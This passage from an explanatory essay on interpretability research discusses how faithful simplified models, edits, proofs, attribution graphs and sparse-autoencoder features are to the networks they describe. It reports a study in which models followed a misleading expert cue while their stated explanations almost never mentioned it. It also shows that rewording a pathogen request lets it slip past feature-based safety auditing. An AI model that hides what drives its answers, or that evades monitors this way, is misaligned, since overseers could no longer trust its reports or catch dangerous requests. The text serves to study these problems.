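A simplified model can also make researchers too optimistic about the network. Another simplification made the layer attend to only one bracket at a time. It matched the network on new patterns but not on brackets nested more deeply than in training. On those, the network was right about 75 per cent of the time, and the simplified version did slightly better.

Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger models trained to complete Java code. When they simplified one attention head that seems to help copy earlier words, 75 per cent of the predictions for repeated words stayed the same in Java, but as few as 61 per cent did in programming languages that were not in the training data. They found no clear gap on more deeply nested Java code. They suspect that such methods keep the features that vary most and drop weaker ones, which may matter only on unfamiliar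 inputs. In the bracket network, the simplified version captured whether the nesting depth was odd or even but lost finer detail. This also supports the objection to idealisation, because a feature's size is a poor guide to its importance.

The two studies are compatible. Huang and colleagues check on each new input whether the network still seems to be using the algorithm, whereas the simplified models are built on the assumption that it is. A high score on familiar inputs isn't enough to predict behaviour under new conditions, so anyone who wants to do that should either use a check that runs on every input or test the algorithm on inputs of the new kind.

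### Changing behaviour without explaining it

Editing a network to change its behaviour can require less faithfulness than explaining or predicting it. The edit has to work on the inputs where it will be used and leave the network's other behaviour intact, but it need not follow a route that the network normally uses. The diagonal swap in the tiny network reliably changed the output even though no ordinary input sent information along that route.

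A successful edit is not evidence of how the network works. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, compared the two in a setting with a known cause. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence in which an expert supposedly endorsed a wrong option. This cue made three language models choose the wrong option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When asked to explain their answers, three of the four models in the full study mentioned the cue in at most 1.8 per cent of cases. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether a model still uses the cue internally while it writes the explanation.

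In the most promising case, a direction in one model's activations recovered the identity of the cue almost perfectly. Intervening along it had the largest effect in the study, larger than intervening along random directions with similar geometry. But Eftekharizadeh also fitted a direction in the same way after scrambling the labels that recorded which option the cue had named. This direction contained no real information about the cue, yet it reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect. Most of the effect therefore came from pushing the activations in a direction that the fitting procedure tends to find whatever the labels are.

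Two other kinds of test, finding important components and copying activations between runs, also failed their controls in the three main models. A fourth model passed on one measure, but the real and control edits differed in size, which may explain why it passed. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the tests did not establish that the models use the cue, since the models could use it through a route the tests missed.

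Even an edit with a clear meaning can leave several explanations open. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) discusses a method from Anthropic in which one copy of a model describes an activation in English and another reconstructs the activation from the description. When the model was about to end a line of verse with "rabbit", the researchers changed the word in the description to "mouse" and added the resulting difference in the reconstruction to the model's activations. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. This is strong evidence of influence, but a 50 per cent success rate would be too low for many practical uses.

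In another experiment, they changed a description so that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded, and the model's choices changed too. The researchers took this as evidence that the description had revealed the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the activation could equally represent the task's instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, because the edit would have the same effect in each case.

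This dispute may not matter to someone who only wants to change the choice, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to monitor the model, because monitoring requires evidence that the network itself uses the variable. In the absurd test where a subject's gender appeared to control the verb, swapping gender made "are" more likely, but reading the gender from the activations would not have helped predict the verb.

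### Ruling out a rare behaviour

A bank that wants to be sure a network never takes an applicant's sex into account has to consider every application the network could receive and every route by which sex could affect the decision, including routes through unmapped variables. One decision that changes with the applicant's sex refutes the claim. An average score hides such cases. If a network behaves harmfully on one input in a million, an algorithm that omits the harmful behaviour can still match the network on 99.9999 per cent of inputs, and random testing is unlikely to expose the omission without millions of inputs.

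A mathematical proof can cover inputs that nobody has tested. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses an understanding of how small transformers work to prove lower bounds on their accuracy. The study trained 151 networks to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, a task with 16.8 million possible inputs. The networks pay more attention to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of one, and then copy the number they attend to.

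Each proof consists of a calculation on a network's weights and an argument that the result can never exceed the network's true accuracy. For any part of the network that the researchers' explanation doesn't cover, the calculation uses the values that would lower accuracy most. This is a form of ablation with worst-case replacements instead of zeros or averages.

The explanation leaves the calculation with far fewer cases to check. Attention mixes information from the four positions, and Gross and colleagues show that if a network of this kind is right on certain extreme inputs, it is also right on the mixtures between them. For example, the calculation covers the input (5, 20, 40, 7) by checking simpler inputs such as (5, 5, 40, 7) and (20, 20, 40, 7). Many inputs share the same simpler ones.

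| Proof | Proven accuracy, on average | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 99.92% | 141 trillion |
| Check only inputs with up to three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use the full explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, without a technique for combining limits more tightly | 34.9% | 2 million |
| A cruder approximation of one part of the network | 0.0003% | 2 million |

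The second proof takes about four million times less arithmetic than trying every input, and loosens the limit by less than five percentage points. The third takes 16 times less arithmetic than the second, but loosens the limit by another 25 points. When Gross and colleagues compared proofs of the same length, the limit tended to be tighter for networks that their simplification described more faithfully. The tightness of the limit is therefore a measure of faithfulness that can't be improved by ignoring parts of the network that don't fit the explanation.

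These are still limits on average accuracy. A proof that a network is right on at least 95.3 per cent of inputs still allows it to be wrong on nearly 800,000 of them. The same method can prove limits on any formally defined property, so in principle it could show that the share of harmful outputs is zero. That would require a formal definition of harm and a proof with no slack, and the shorter proofs have a lot of slack.

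Much of the slack comes from small errors that have no recognisable pattern. In the part of the network that decides where to attend, one simple pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next, but ignoring everything else can still make the proof useless. If the researchers simplify each of the matrices that produce this pattern separately, they have to assume that the leftover errors combine in the worst possible way, and the resulting limit on the error is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. They suggest estimating the typical case instead of the worst one, which might make the method practical for larger networks but would give up the guarantee.

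Later work has extended the method to other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) compares rival explanations of the same kind of network by turning each into a proof. The better explanation gave shorter proofs of tighter limits. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using such proofs to test accuracy and simplicity together. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main obstacle for larger models is that people have had to write the proofs by hand. The paper explores a way around this using crosscoders, networks trained to find sparse features in a model's activations. For now, such guarantees are realistic for one-layer networks with a few dozen symbols, but not for a whole language model.

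### Attribution graphs and their stand-ins

Anthropic's attribution graphs, introduced in 2025, are meant to explain one answer at a time. Each graph shows which internal features contributed to which others in producing an output. Because the original model's activations are hard to read, the researchers first train a replacement model that imitates the original using features they can interpret, then draw the graph for the replacement.

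Šekrst and Geld describe an example in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph showed a feature for Texas becoming active before the answer "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature in the original model and added one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This intervention confirmed what had been only a hypothesis based on the graph, because a replacement model that misrepresented the original would tend to predict effects that don't occur.

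The test still partly depends on the replacement model, because researchers manipulate that model's features and have judged it only by its outputs. For explaining a single answer, an average match over many prompts matters less than whether the two models agree on that prompt and whether the predicted effects appear in the original. Meeting that standard takes a lot of human effort for each prompt and gives little assurance about other prompts.

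Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, show how easily such an explanation can change. They studied sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which replace individual layers, in five small language models. In one example, a request about culturing a pathogen activated features for pathogens. After a slight rewording, the strongest features were for workplace culture instead, so a safety auditor who relied on them would have let the request through.

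They compared the 20 strongest features before and after a change, using the same measure of overlap as for circuits. When they replaced one word with a synonym, the overlap in the worst layer ranged from 0.27 to 0.70, depending on the model and the type of replacement. An overlap of 0.27 means only eight or nine of the 20 features stayed the same. When another model rephrased the whole sentence, the overlap dropped to between 0.05 and 0.38. The replacements don't account for all of this instability, because GPT-2 itself changed its prediction of the next word after 21 per cent of the single-word changes.

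Ladner and Althoff also calculate a guaranteed upper limit on the difference between a layer and its replacement for every combination of synonyms in a sentence. Retraining one of GPT-2's sparse autoencoders to lower this limit reduced it by about 90 per cent. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably survived every combination of synonyms. The guarantees apply to one layer at a time and to inputs close to particular sentences, because verification software can't yet handle a whole model. Such a guarantee is unnecessary for a claim about a single answer, but an auditor who uses the features to block dangerous requests needs one.

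### Stating the tolerance in advance

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines inherent interpretability in a way that makes the required faithfulness explicit. The paper is from Guide Labs, a company that trains language models to be interpretable from the start. Under its definition, a model is inherently interpretable only relative to a stated kind of explanation, a stated set of interventions and two numbers.

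The first number, ξ, is the tolerance. Before anyone intervenes, the explanation must predict how much the score of an output word will change, and the prediction must be within ξ of the actual change:

|actual change − predicted change| ≤ ξ

The second number, ζ, is a threshold for coverage. Coverage here means the share of a prediction that the named variables account for, not the share of inputs. If a word's score is 10 and the named concepts contribute 8 of it, coverage is 80 per cent, and the model must report the remaining 2 as unexplained. The definition also requires the variables to be part of the calculation that produces the output, the model to have been trained on the kind of altered state that the interventions create, and the descriptions that people read to be accurate.

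Their model, Steerling-8B, meets the first requirement with no error for its concepts. Just before the output, it passes its activations through a layer of concepts whose contributions add up, so removing a concept changes the score by exactly the contribution computed for it in that layer. Madsen and colleagues say the model comes within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

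An exact match at this step doesn't explain how the earlier layers determine which concepts to activate, and Madsen and colleagues don't claim to have explained the whole model. As Jacovi and Goldberg warn, inherent interpretability is also a claim that needs testing like any other.

The definition's main advantage is that people must choose the two numbers before they rely on an explanation. The definition doesn't set either number, since a tolerance that is fine for finding out why a chatbot mentioned football could be far too loose for a medical decision. The two numbers also don't cover every kind of failure. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. The explanation could predict the effect of every edit to that concept exactly, with a tolerance of zero and full coverage, but the bank in the earlier example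 would still not know that gender had affected the decision.
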